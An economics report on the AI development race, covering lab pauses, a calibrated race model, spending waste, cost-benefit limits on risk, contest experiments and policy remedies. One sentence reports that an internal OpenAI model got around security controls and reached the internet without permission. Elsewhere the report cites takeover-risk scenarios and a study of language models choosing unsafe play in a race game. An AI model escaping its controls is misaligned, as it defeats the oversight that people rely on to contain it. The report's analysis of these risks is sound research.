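By the autumn of 2026, some leaders of AI companies were publicly asking for the race to slow down. In September, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such pacing.

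Two companies also slowed some of their own work. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI later said that the pause had hurt it competitively. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

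Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial in a race where US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Business Standard reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making later models more capable.

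UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up for part of the lost time. But Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and said that it would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. This shift from speed to safety within one company might not show up in total spending at all.

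These actions are hard to reconcile with the strictest reading of Tan's argument, in which a player gains nothing by waiting and even a limited disaster would not slow the race. OpenAI paused after an incident, and Anthropic slowed down without one. Both companies presumably thought their own precautions would affect the risk. When a player's precautions do affect it, the shared loss no longer cancels out.

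Still, a pause of a few weeks is weak evidence that either company would stop if a rival were about to overtake it. OpenAI asked for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones, and Amodei had similarly worried in January about whether others would slow down too. A company might also announce a delay to save money rather than because it fears a catastrophe. The Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that a slowdown suits the laboratories because each new model costs them far more than the last.

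According to the same article, an agreement among competitors to slow down might count as a cartel, and OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, pacing can happen without an agreement if rivals can see one another's restraint and expect it to continue. Anthropic's announcement made its restraint visible, but Anthropic attributed that restraint to its own safety standard rather than to anything a rival had done or promised. If other laboratories delayed their next models in response, that would look much more like pacing. If they used the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic would have to decide in January whether it could wait any longer.

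## How large is the added risk compared with the wasted effort?

How much a six-week delay matters depends on how much danger the race adds. Most of the percentages so far came from round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, but Gan ties a model of the race to published forecasts about AI. The labs in this model have a given stock of computing power and choose only how to use it, so the model gives a figure for added risk but not for wasted spending. For wasted spending, we can look at the budgets of the companies that build the data centres.

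### Three labs and a dangerous period

Gan's model covers the period between an AI that fully automates coding and one that beats top human experts at almost every cognitive task. Three identical labs each keep 5 percent of their computing power for safety research and divide the rest between capability research and serving paying customers. More capability research ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before each advance.

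Each lab chooses its research share to maximise

e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (B + qV).

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens, where H is the average of the cumulative hazards on the three labs' research paths. The second is a discount for waiting T months, at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month. A surviving lab is worth B, and with probability q it also wins a prize V, which Gan sets at three times B. A one-year lead in arrival date multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time.

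When the three labs race, each puts half of its computing power into capability research. The dangerous period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule would instead give all three the research share that maximises their joint payoff. Research then falls to 0.06 percent of computing power, the dangerous period lengthens to 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to about 6 percent.

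The author calculates from these figures that racing labs can expect only 30 percent of the joint payoff they would get under the rule. They lose the other 70 percent without spending any extra money. Three players in a simple Tullock contest lose a similar share, 67 percent of the prize, but all of it through effort.

### Two causes that multiply each other

Racing labs go faster than the common rule would allow because they want the prize and because they ignore part of the hazard they create. Gan separates the two causes by asking how much safer a month of delay must make the industry before a lab will accept the delay.

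Under the common rule, a month of delay reduces the labs' future value by 0.25 percent, so they wait as long as each month lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab that delays loses another 2.5 percent by falling behind its rivals, for a total of 2.75 percent. A lab that slows down alone also removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together. It will therefore wait a month only if the same delay by all three would cut the hazard by at least 8.25 points (three times 2.75), which is 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

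| | Cut in hazard needed to justify a month's delay | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.25 points | 50% | 75% |
| Race in which each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 33% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 6% |

If the contest ends first, the risk drops from 75 to 12 percent. This removes 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule, so the contest seems to explain 91 percent of the gap. But if the labs first start counting all the hazard they add, the risk falls to 33 percent, and ending the contest afterwards removes another 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

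The order matters because ignoring two-thirds of the hazard triples a lab's existing incentive to hurry. That incentive is the loss from waiting, which is only 0.25 percent a month without a contest but 2.75 percent with one. Neither cause alone comes close to producing a race at 50 percent research, so the 91 percent figure for the contest includes damage that also requires the uncounted hazard.

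### Less danger and more labs

Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, so racing adds 21 percentage points instead of 69. Ending the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap, but the contest's average share of the added risk over both orders falls to 44 percent, less than the uncounted hazard's share. With less danger to hold the labs back, a much weaker contest is enough to explain why they put half their computing power into research.

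Adding labs makes the race faster. In the 75 percent scenario, two labs would put 11 percent of their computing power into research, and the risk would be 53 percent. With four or five labs, research would reach the 95 percent maximum and the risk would be 81 percent. Each added lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and shrinks the part of the total hazard that any one lab can remove by slowing down. These figures assume that the industry's hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs.

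### What went into the model and where it fails

The 75 percent is an input taken from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The proposals describe a year and a half at full speed with a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and offer these numbers "for the sake of example". Gan also assumes the 50 percent research share, then sets how strongly the contest rewards a head start so that labs will race at that share. The whole description of the race is therefore assumed, and the model calculates only how the labs would behave under a common rule or without one of the two causes.

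The risk depends heavily on the reward for a head start, which nobody has measured. If the reward were half as strong, the labs would put 8 percent of their computing power into research and the risk would be 49 percent. If it were twice as strong, they would put in the maximum and the risk would be 81 percent. The risk under the common rule is steadier. For example, if safety knowledge grew a quarter more slowly, that risk would rise only from 5.8 to 7.4 percent.

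The calibration fails if the dangerous period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, because no reward for a head start then makes labs settle at 50 percent research. Each month in a short period is so dangerous that extra months of exposure cancel much of the benefit of going slowly. With a nine-month period, a lab whose rivals put half their computing power into research would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to go as fast as it could. This is a problem because the forecasts that Gan cites for the length of the period have medians between 9 and 18 months. If the reward for a head start stays at its original value, labs in periods too short for the calibration go as fast as they can, and the risk is 77 to 79 percent.

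The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. Labs would then put more than half their computing power into research even if speed had no effect on who won. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, which is below that threshold. Gan replies that such surveys don't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future. That is reasonable, but the model is still least informative about the risks many researchers consider likely.

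### How much AI spending is waste?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). We can treat $740 billion as a rough ceiling on what the race wastes in a year. It includes projects unrelated to AI, such as warehouses, but leaves out the labs' payrolls and other companies' spending. SpaceX alone plans to invest $88 billion this year, according to Finance.ua's summary of a *Financial Times* report, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

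Much of this money isn't wasted, because the same data centres that train new models also run existing ones for customers. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses. Amazon's third-quarter cloud revenue rose 39 percent in a year to $46 billion. In Gan's scenario, an assumed 45 percent of computing power serves customers. If that share held for the four companies, their waste would be about half the ceiling even if all their research were useless.

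The research also has some value, because a second programme can bring a discovery forward, as in Loury's model, and some of what labs learn spreads to other scientists and firms. The clearest waste is probably duplication, where several labs secretly run the same experiments. Rushing also costs money, but some of that is a transfer. If labs bid up the price of chips, the extra money goes to the chipmaker and uses up no resources.

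Company accounts can't show how much of the spending is wasted. In the third quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they took in, after a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. They may have built too much, or they may just be paying now for equipment that will earn money for years. A data centre's profit also may not match its value to society, because it can make money partly by taking customers from a rival, which is no gain to society, or lose money while giving its users far more than they pay for. The wasted share could be a tenth or a half, so it's worth trying several values.

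### The break-even probability

Earlier, we used the break-even rule to find the outside loss at which expected harm equals wasted effort. If we assume a loss instead, we can find the break-even probability by dividing the wasted effort by that loss.

The lowest of the three losses used here is one year of world output, roughly $120 trillion. The other two are based on the value of lives. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US government agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that value, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. The $10 million is also about 120 times US output per person. Valuing each life in the world at 120 times world output per person gives 120 years of world output, or $14,400 trillion.

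For each year of spending, the table shows how much the race would have to raise the probability of catastrophe for the expected loss to equal the waste.

| What a catastrophe costs | If all $740 billion is waste | If half is waste | If a tenth is waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of world output | 0.62 points | 0.31 points | 0.06 points |
| Every life in the United States | 0.022 points | 0.011 points | 0.002 points |
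| Every life in the world, in proportion to income | 0.005 points | 0.003 points | 0.0005 points |

The added risk in Gan's scenarios far exceeds all of these. Eighteen months of spending at the 2026 rate comes to $1.1 trillion. If a catastrophe cost only one year of world output, 69 extra percentage points of risk would mean an expected loss of $83 trillion, about 75 times the spending. With Gan's lower starting risk, the 21 extra points would mean an expected loss of $25 trillion, or 23 times the spending.

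One year of output is also a very low estimate of the loss from the disaster in these scenarios. If a life is valued at 120 years of output per person, a year of total output equals the loss from one person in 120 dying, with no other damage.

The comparison is closer if the race is long and only mildly dangerous. Ten years at $740 billion a year would cost $7.4 trillion. If all of that were waste and a catastrophe cost a year of world output, racing would have to raise the chance of catastrophe by 6 percentage points over the decade to do as much harm as the waste. Many people who take the danger seriously would doubt that racing adds that much. But if the loss is measured by the value of American lives alone, 0.2 points would be enough.

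### What people would pay to avoid the risk

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much it would be worth paying to make AI safer. If a person's life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to them, which is more than a year of US output per person. For all Americans, the total is $34 trillion, about 46 times what the four companies will spend in 2026. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

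The best amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output a year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of output a year.

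But in a third of the simulations, the best amount was zero. Spending nothing is best, approximately, when

(share of removable risk that a year's output would remove) × (years) × (willingness to pay, in years of output)

is less than 1. In the main case, this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending worked only a fifth as well, it would be 0.6, and Jones's model would recommend spending nothing on a risk that people would gladly pay trillions to avoid. The size of the harm alone therefore doesn't tell us what to do about it. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

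### How much risk the benefits would justify

AI may also bring large benefits, and a fair comparison has to include them. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. Jones values a year of an American's life at about six times what that person consumes in a year. In the simplest version, it's worth running the AI for longer as long as

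(yearly risk of extinction) × (value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption) < growth rate.

With a 1 percent yearly risk, the left side is 6 percent and society should go ahead, but with a 2 percent yearly risk, the left side is 12 percent and society should never start.

As people grow richer, another year of life becomes worth more compared with further consumption, so at some point they should stop running the AI. The best time to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, society runs the AI for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. At a coefficient of 2, society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent.

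Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk worth taking for permanent 10 percent growth. With a coefficient of 2, it is 4.9 percent. Even unlimited wealth would raise it only to 7.1 percent, because at that coefficient the benefit from consumption has an upper limit. If AI also halved the yearly death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to 29 percent, since people would be trading one chance of dying against another.

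These limits depend heavily on the model. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that with a coefficient of 1.5 and growth of 30 percent a year, society should develop AI only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. Jones's formula, calculated for this report with the same coefficient and growth rate, gives a limit of about 14 percent. Both models are reasonable, yet their limits differ by a factor of about fifty, which is a good reason not to treat either limit as a safety standard.

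### What waiting would cost

Jones's limits compare developing AI with never having it, but a slower race would still produce AI, only later. Gan's common rule delays it by 51 months. The author used Jones's equations to calculate the largest risk worth taking to avoid that delay, if waiting removed the risk completely. Risk aversion is 2 and growth with AI is 10 percent in every row.

| Benefits of AI | Risk worth taking to have AI at all | Risk worth taking to have it 51 months sooner |
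|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Faster growth and half the death rate | 29% | 2.6% |
| The same, with much more weight on the future | 91% | 2.1% |

The last row shows why the distinction matters. Jones was surprised to find that people who care more about the distant future should accept a far higher risk if AI lengthens lives, because every later generation would benefit. But those generations miss the benefit only if AI never comes. They would lose little from a delay of about four years, so concern for them is a weak reason to race.

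Delay still loses something of value. If racing added half a percentage point of risk, avoiding the delay would be worth that risk in all three rows. If it added 21 or 69 points, as in Gan's scenarios, waiting would be much better. That stays true with a risk aversion of 1, where the figures in the last column for the first two rows would be about 3 and 5 percent.

The cost of delay is also much larger than the wasted effort. If we value each life at 120 years of output, avoiding a 0.8 percent risk is worth more than $100 trillion. The four companies would spend about $3 trillion in 51 months at the 2026 rate. So if AI would bring around 10 percent growth, the choice of how fast to go is mostly a trade-off between danger and delay, and wasted spending hardly affects it. If AI were much less useful, delay would cost less and the waste would matter more.

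### Disputed risks and disputed values

The probability of catastrophe is the weakest input in all these calculations. AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan takes the 25 percent from a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Growiec and Prettner use 1 percent to represent the views of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is very low. None of these figures measures how much of the risk comes from racing, which is what the comparison needs.

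A sceptic might believe that the total risk is 1 percent and that racing causes a tenth of it, so the added risk is 0.1 percentage points. At that level, how the added risk compares with the wasted effort depends on how we value the loss. If a catastrophe cost a year of world output, the expected loss would be $120 billion, less than the ceiling on one year's waste. If we instead counted every American life at $10 million, the expected loss would be $3.4 trillion, well above the ceiling.

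Even if we place a very high value on lives, the case against racing still depends on how much racing adds to the probability of catastrophe. With the highest loss in the break-even table, an added risk of one in 20,000 is enough to outweigh all the spending. Nobody can tell one in 20,000 from one in a million for a technology with no track record, so a sceptic can reasonably refuse to act on that row alone. The direction of the effect is also debatable. Jones cites work by Aschenbrenner and Trammell, who suggest that it may be best to speed up growth to get through a dangerous period sooner.

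Economists infer the $10 million figure from how people respond to small risks, such as the extra pay they want for slightly dangerous work. Someone might pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, but almost nobody could pay $7.5 million to avoid a 75 percent chance. The figure therefore suits the small probabilities in the break-even table better than it suits Gan's main scenario. Scaling it by income also treats a poor person's death as a smaller loss than a rich person's. If every life counted for $10 million, the world total would be about $82,000 trillion, nearly six times the highest loss in the table.

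Jones's models also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones notes that many people feel the two risks should be treated differently, and that following this instinct could lower the limits on acceptable risk. The safety spending figures are based only on people alive today. Including an equal number of future people raises the best level of safety spending in the main case from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of output.

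Counting every possible future person would push the number much higher. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, think this isn't useful because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today to reduce the risk. They think a democratic government couldn't base its policy on that. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

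## What have experiments found?

The case against racing depends on how rivals behave, and so far it has relied mostly on models that assume rivals calculate correctly and care only about their own payoffs. Experiments with volunteers and small cash prizes can test some of those assumptions.

### Volunteers spend more than the theory predicts

Researchers have run Tullock contests in laboratories since the late 1980s, and the volunteers usually spend more than the equilibrium amount. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2012), in *Overdissipation and Convergence in Rent-seeking Experiments*, ran a typical version with 36 students. Groups of four competed for a prize of 80 laboratory francs, worth £2, and each student chose an effort between 0 and 80. The students played 30 contests, with new opponents each time, and were paid for five picked at random.

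In equilibrium each student would spend 15, and the group would spend 60, or three-quarters of the prize. The students actually spent 26.2 on average, or about 105 per group. This was 1.3 times the prize, so they lost money on average. Their choices covered the whole range from 0 to 80, and the most common were close to zero. Average effort fell slightly with experience but stayed well above the equilibrium.

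Other researchers have blamed such overspending on mistakes, misjudged odds and the pleasure of winning. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the rules of the contest matter too. In a version where each extra unit of effort cost more than the last, they compared two ways of awarding the prize: drawing one winner, which is more like a race that one team wins, and dividing the prize in proportion to effort. The equilibrium effort was 15 under both rules, but dividing the prize removed about two-thirds of the excess seen with the draw.

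If effort also carried risk, this overspending would make the contest more dangerous than it would be in equilibrium. The author put the students' contest into the total-effort model, with a hazard of 0.001 per unit of effort. Four equilibrium players would spend 55.7 in total and run a 5.4 percent risk of catastrophe. The students spent about as much as equilibrium players would if they valued winning at 140 instead of 80. If the danger didn't reduce that extra desire to win, the group would spend 92.7 and run an 8.9 percent risk.

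Uneven spending could raise the risk further. Suppose each player's risk is proportional to the square of its effort. Four players who spend 26.2 each then create about three times the risk of four who spend the equilibrium amount of 15. If two of them spend nothing and the other two spend 52.4 each, total effort and the dissipation ratio don't change, but the risk is about six times the equilibrium level.

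These results may not carry over to a real race. Volunteers might take more care if they could see the danger. A £2 prize is also tiny, and if Dickson and colleagues are right that people compete harder for small prizes than for large ones, companies might not overspend at all.

### A resource that overuse can destroy

The closest laboratory counterpart to risk that grows with total effort comes from research on shared resources such as fisheries. In Walker and Gardner (1992), *Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources*, groups drew on a resource over repeated rounds, knowing they might destroy it and end the game. The probability of destruction was proportional to the group's total use, according to a follow-up study, *Communication in a Common Pool Resource Environment with Probalistic Destruction*. Each participant kept the gain from their own use, while the whole group bore the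 added risk.

In one version there was practically no safe level of use, and the equilibrium carried a significant risk of destruction. Every group destroyed the resource, most quickly. Even a moderate risk per round makes destruction likely over many rounds. A group that runs a 20 percent risk each round has a 33 percent chance of getting through five rounds and an 11 percent chance of getting through ten.

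Another version had a safe zone in which the resource could not be destroyed. Staying in the zone was an equilibrium and would have earned the group nearly the maximum. Some groups moved towards it, but they generally failed to stay there and destroyed the resource. Walker and Gardner report a significant loss of potential earnings in every case.

The safe zone resembles the pacing equilibrium in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a model that doesn't predict whether firms facing a moderate hazard will pace themselves or race. These groups mostly reached the bad outcome, although they had no prize to race for and would bear the whole loss themselves. But they couldn't talk to one another, and destruction cost them only future earnings. People who can negotiate and who fear for their lives may do better.

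### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied the choice between speed and safety directly. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played one of two companies in a technology race, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more at once:

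| Your choice | Points if your rival plays Safe | Points if your rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, which makes nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two companies split them if they were level. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

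The first theoretical predictions are for companies that make the same choice in every round. The payoffs below follow from formulas in the paper.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, a company does best by matching its rival, so there are two equilibria, one where both play Safe and one where both play Unsafe. At 60 percent, two companies that always play Unsafe earn less than half of what two that always play Safe earn. Neither pair spends anything on racing, so the dissipation ratio is zero for both.

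The prediction changes when companies can react to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's last choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always playing Safe is then never an equilibrium, because a rival can play Unsafe once, go half a step ahead and stay there. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90 percent, playing Unsafe once carries only a 10 percent risk and earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying level.

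With these four strategies, both companies almost always play Unsafe at 10 and 60 percent. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to start with Safe and copy each other, so both stay safe. If a rival always plays Unsafe, a copier falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up. It loses the race but avoids the setback risk, and by the author's calculation it earns 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 for matching the rival from the start. At 60 percent, matching the rival earns 27.2 points, more than deliberately losing the race.

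### How people played

The participants were much less sensitive to risk than that. They chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the data did not support it. The data also did not support a second prediction, that people's appetite for risk in a separate gambling task would be related to how often they chose Unsafe.

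The higher rate at 10 percent risk is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but the researchers added that condition after seeing the first results. South Africans made up 69 percent of participants at 10 percent risk and 23 percent at 60 percent risk. The differences between risk levels are no longer significant once the analysis controls for nationality and other characteristics.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded in kind. In an even race, if a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the rival multiplied the player's odds of switching to Unsafe by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. Pacing requires rivals to respond to each other like this, but such responses can also spread recklessness.

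The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being a full step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance (p = 0.113) without controlling for the player's first choice. After a round in which both had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, with leaders more likely to choose Unsafe again. The effect of falling behind is better treated as a hypothesis for a new experiment than as an established result.

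The researchers also built an evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. It roughly matches the observed rates, but only when players respond very weakly to differences in earnings. With choices that random, the model would predict close to 50 percent Unsafe at almost any risk level, so the match does little to explain why people played as they did.

### Language models and larger races

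In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 33 percent, but it chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. People's choices barely changed between those two risk levels.

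The study also ran races with three, four and five companies, using two small OpenAI models.

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more or less safe as companies joined, and each figure comes from only 30 races. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 55 percent of the time against a single rival, but the large difference from the three-company races may not be due to the third company. Pham and colleagues did not match the two-company races with the larger ones, and adding companies also changed the instructions and the payoffs. If every company plays Safe, each earns 1 point a round with two companies, nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore can't isolate the effect of the number of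 rivals.

The models also may not have understood the game well. The researchers tested a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. The wording of the prompt also strongly affected play. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These results may help predict how AI agents would act in a race, but they are poor evidence about how people running companies would act.

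### The missing experiment

The AI-race game cannot test whether people hold back to protect others, because a setback takes only the winner's earnings. The prediction of safe play at 90 percent depends on this rule, since a company can escape the danger by losing the race. Losing would offer no protection in a shared catastrophe, so the game is more like a product failure that ruins one firm than like a disaster that harms everyone.

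In Walker and Gardner's work, participants shared the danger, but they were not competing for a prize, and no outsiders stood to lose. The contest experiments have a prize and wasted effort but no danger. None of these experiments measures both wasted effort and harm to outsiders.

An experiment that did so could start from the contest with four students and a prize of 80. Each unit of effort would add 0.001 to the cumulative hazard, and a catastrophe would destroy the prize and also take money from bystanders, such as other volunteers or a charity. For some groups, the catastrophe would spare the bystanders. Purely selfish players would spend the same in both conditions, 55.7 in total, so any difference would show how much people weigh harm to bystanders.

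The author calculated that if the bystanders could lose 800, ten times the prize, players who cared about that loss as much as their own would cut their total effort to 32.4, lowering the risk from 5.4 to 3.2 percent. If they gave it a tenth of that weight, their total effort would still be 52.0. Individual choices vary so much in these contests that detecting such a small drop would take many groups.

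The experiment should also vary the number of players while keeping the prize and the hazard per unit of effort fixed, which the language-model study did not do. Letting players divide a fixed budget between speed and safety would show whether competition shifts money towards speed when total spending can't rise. Students playing for a few pounds would not behave exactly like companies with investors, regulators and billions of dollars at stake. But if the students ignored a visible loss to people in the next room, it would be harder to argue that companies will restrain themselves for the sake of strangers.

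## Which remedies cut the risk and not only the waste?

If companies won't hold back for the sake of strangers, a government can still change what racing costs them or what winning is worth. The best policy depends on whether the government wants to save effort or prevent disasters, and in the total-effort model these aims can conflict.

### A tax that leaves spending where it was

Take the same five players, with a prize of 100, a hazard of 0.001 per unit of effort, no private loss and an outside loss of 10,000. If a policy changes the cost of a unit of effort from 1 to c, the equilibrium condition becomes

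e^(−hX) [(n − 1)V/(nX) − hV/n] = c.

The author solved this for several policies.

| Policy | Total effort (X) | What the teams pay | Resources used up | Probability of catastrophe | Expected outside harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 7.0% | 704 |
| Effort becomes half as costly | 135.1 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 12.6% | 1,263 |
| Half the prize goes to the public | 38.1 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 3.7% | 374 |
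| Tax of 1 per unit of effort | 38.1 | 76.3 | 38.1 | 3.7% | 374 |
| Tax of 10 per unit of effort | 7.2 | 79.3 | 7.2 | 0.7% | 72 |

Cheaper effort saves 5.5 in resources but raises the risk to 12.6 percent, because the teams make nearly twice the effort. An economist who counted only waste would still welcome the change.

A tax of 1 does the reverse, roughly halving both effort and risk while slightly raising the total the teams pay. Half of that total is now tax, a transfer that uses up no resources. A dissipation ratio calculated from the teams' accounts would still count it, rising from 0.73 to 0.76, which could make the contest look more wasteful. Under a tax of 10, roughly equal to the harm each unit of effort does to outsiders, the ratio would rise to 0.79, even though the risk would be only a tenth of what it was without the tax.

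The total bill hardly changes because players in a Tullock contest adjust their effort until they are paying close to (n − 1)/n of the prize, here 80. The tax only determines how much of that money goes into racing. Together, the teams keep about 20 with or without the tax of 1, because they save on effort and the prize survives more often. Taking half the prize has the same effect on effort and risk but leaves them with only 10.

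The model makes high taxes look better than they are because contestants' effort produces nothing of value in it. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier model in which excessive taxes on unsafe development can hold back useful innovation, but subsidies for safe development cannot.

These results also depend on risk coming from total effort. In the fixed-budget example, a tax on a firm's whole budget wouldn't change how it splits that budget between speed and safety. Halving the prize wouldn't either, unless the firms also lose something besides the prize in a disaster. In the more decisive version, where five firms each lose 200 in a disaster, halving the prize lowers the risk from 34.8 to 24.2 percent.

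A tax that covers only some of the teams can still cut the risk, but it makes an untaxed team very likely to win. If three of the five teams pay the tax of 1 and the other two don't, total effort falls to 47.1 and the risk to 4.6 percent. Each taxed team then has about a 1 percent chance of winning, and each untaxed team about 48 percent. The tax would raise the risk if the untaxed teams were more than about three times as dangerous per unit of effort as the taxed ones. A government that fears its foreign rivals could therefore object that untaxed rivals would probably win and that they might be dangerous enough to raise the risk.

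### Making the teams pay afterwards

A government could also charge the teams after a disaster. If the five teams had to split the whole outside loss of 10,000 equally, they would cut their effort to 26.3 and the risk to 2.6 percent. They would still race too hard, because each would count only a fifth of the harm it might cause. If the team that caused the disaster had to pay for the whole loss, the charge would have nearly the same effect as the tax of 10.

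With liability of this kind, the loss no longer cancels out in Tan's model. In the earlier example, where the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, a player gains 70 by going first. If only the player that deployed had to pay damages, an award of more than 350 would make going second better. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that count even part of the social loss would also find it easier to pace themselves.

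A company can't pay more than it owns, which weakens liability. If each of the five players could pay at most 100, liability would lower the risk only from 7.0 to 6.5 percent. The worst disasters might also leave no courts to collect the money. A tax avoids these problems because companies pay it before anything goes wrong, but the government has to guess the danger in advance.

### Sharing what the winner gains

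The teams would resist losing half the prize to the public, but they might agree to share that half among themselves. If the five teams split half the prize equally and competed for the rest, their total effort would be 37.8 and the risk would be 3.7 percent. Together they would keep 58.5 instead of 20, because they would waste less and still collect the whole prize.

Bova and colleagues study a similar arrangement called a windfall clause, in which firms promise to donate a share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. They add it to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, which has no wasted effort, so the clause can help only by reducing risk.

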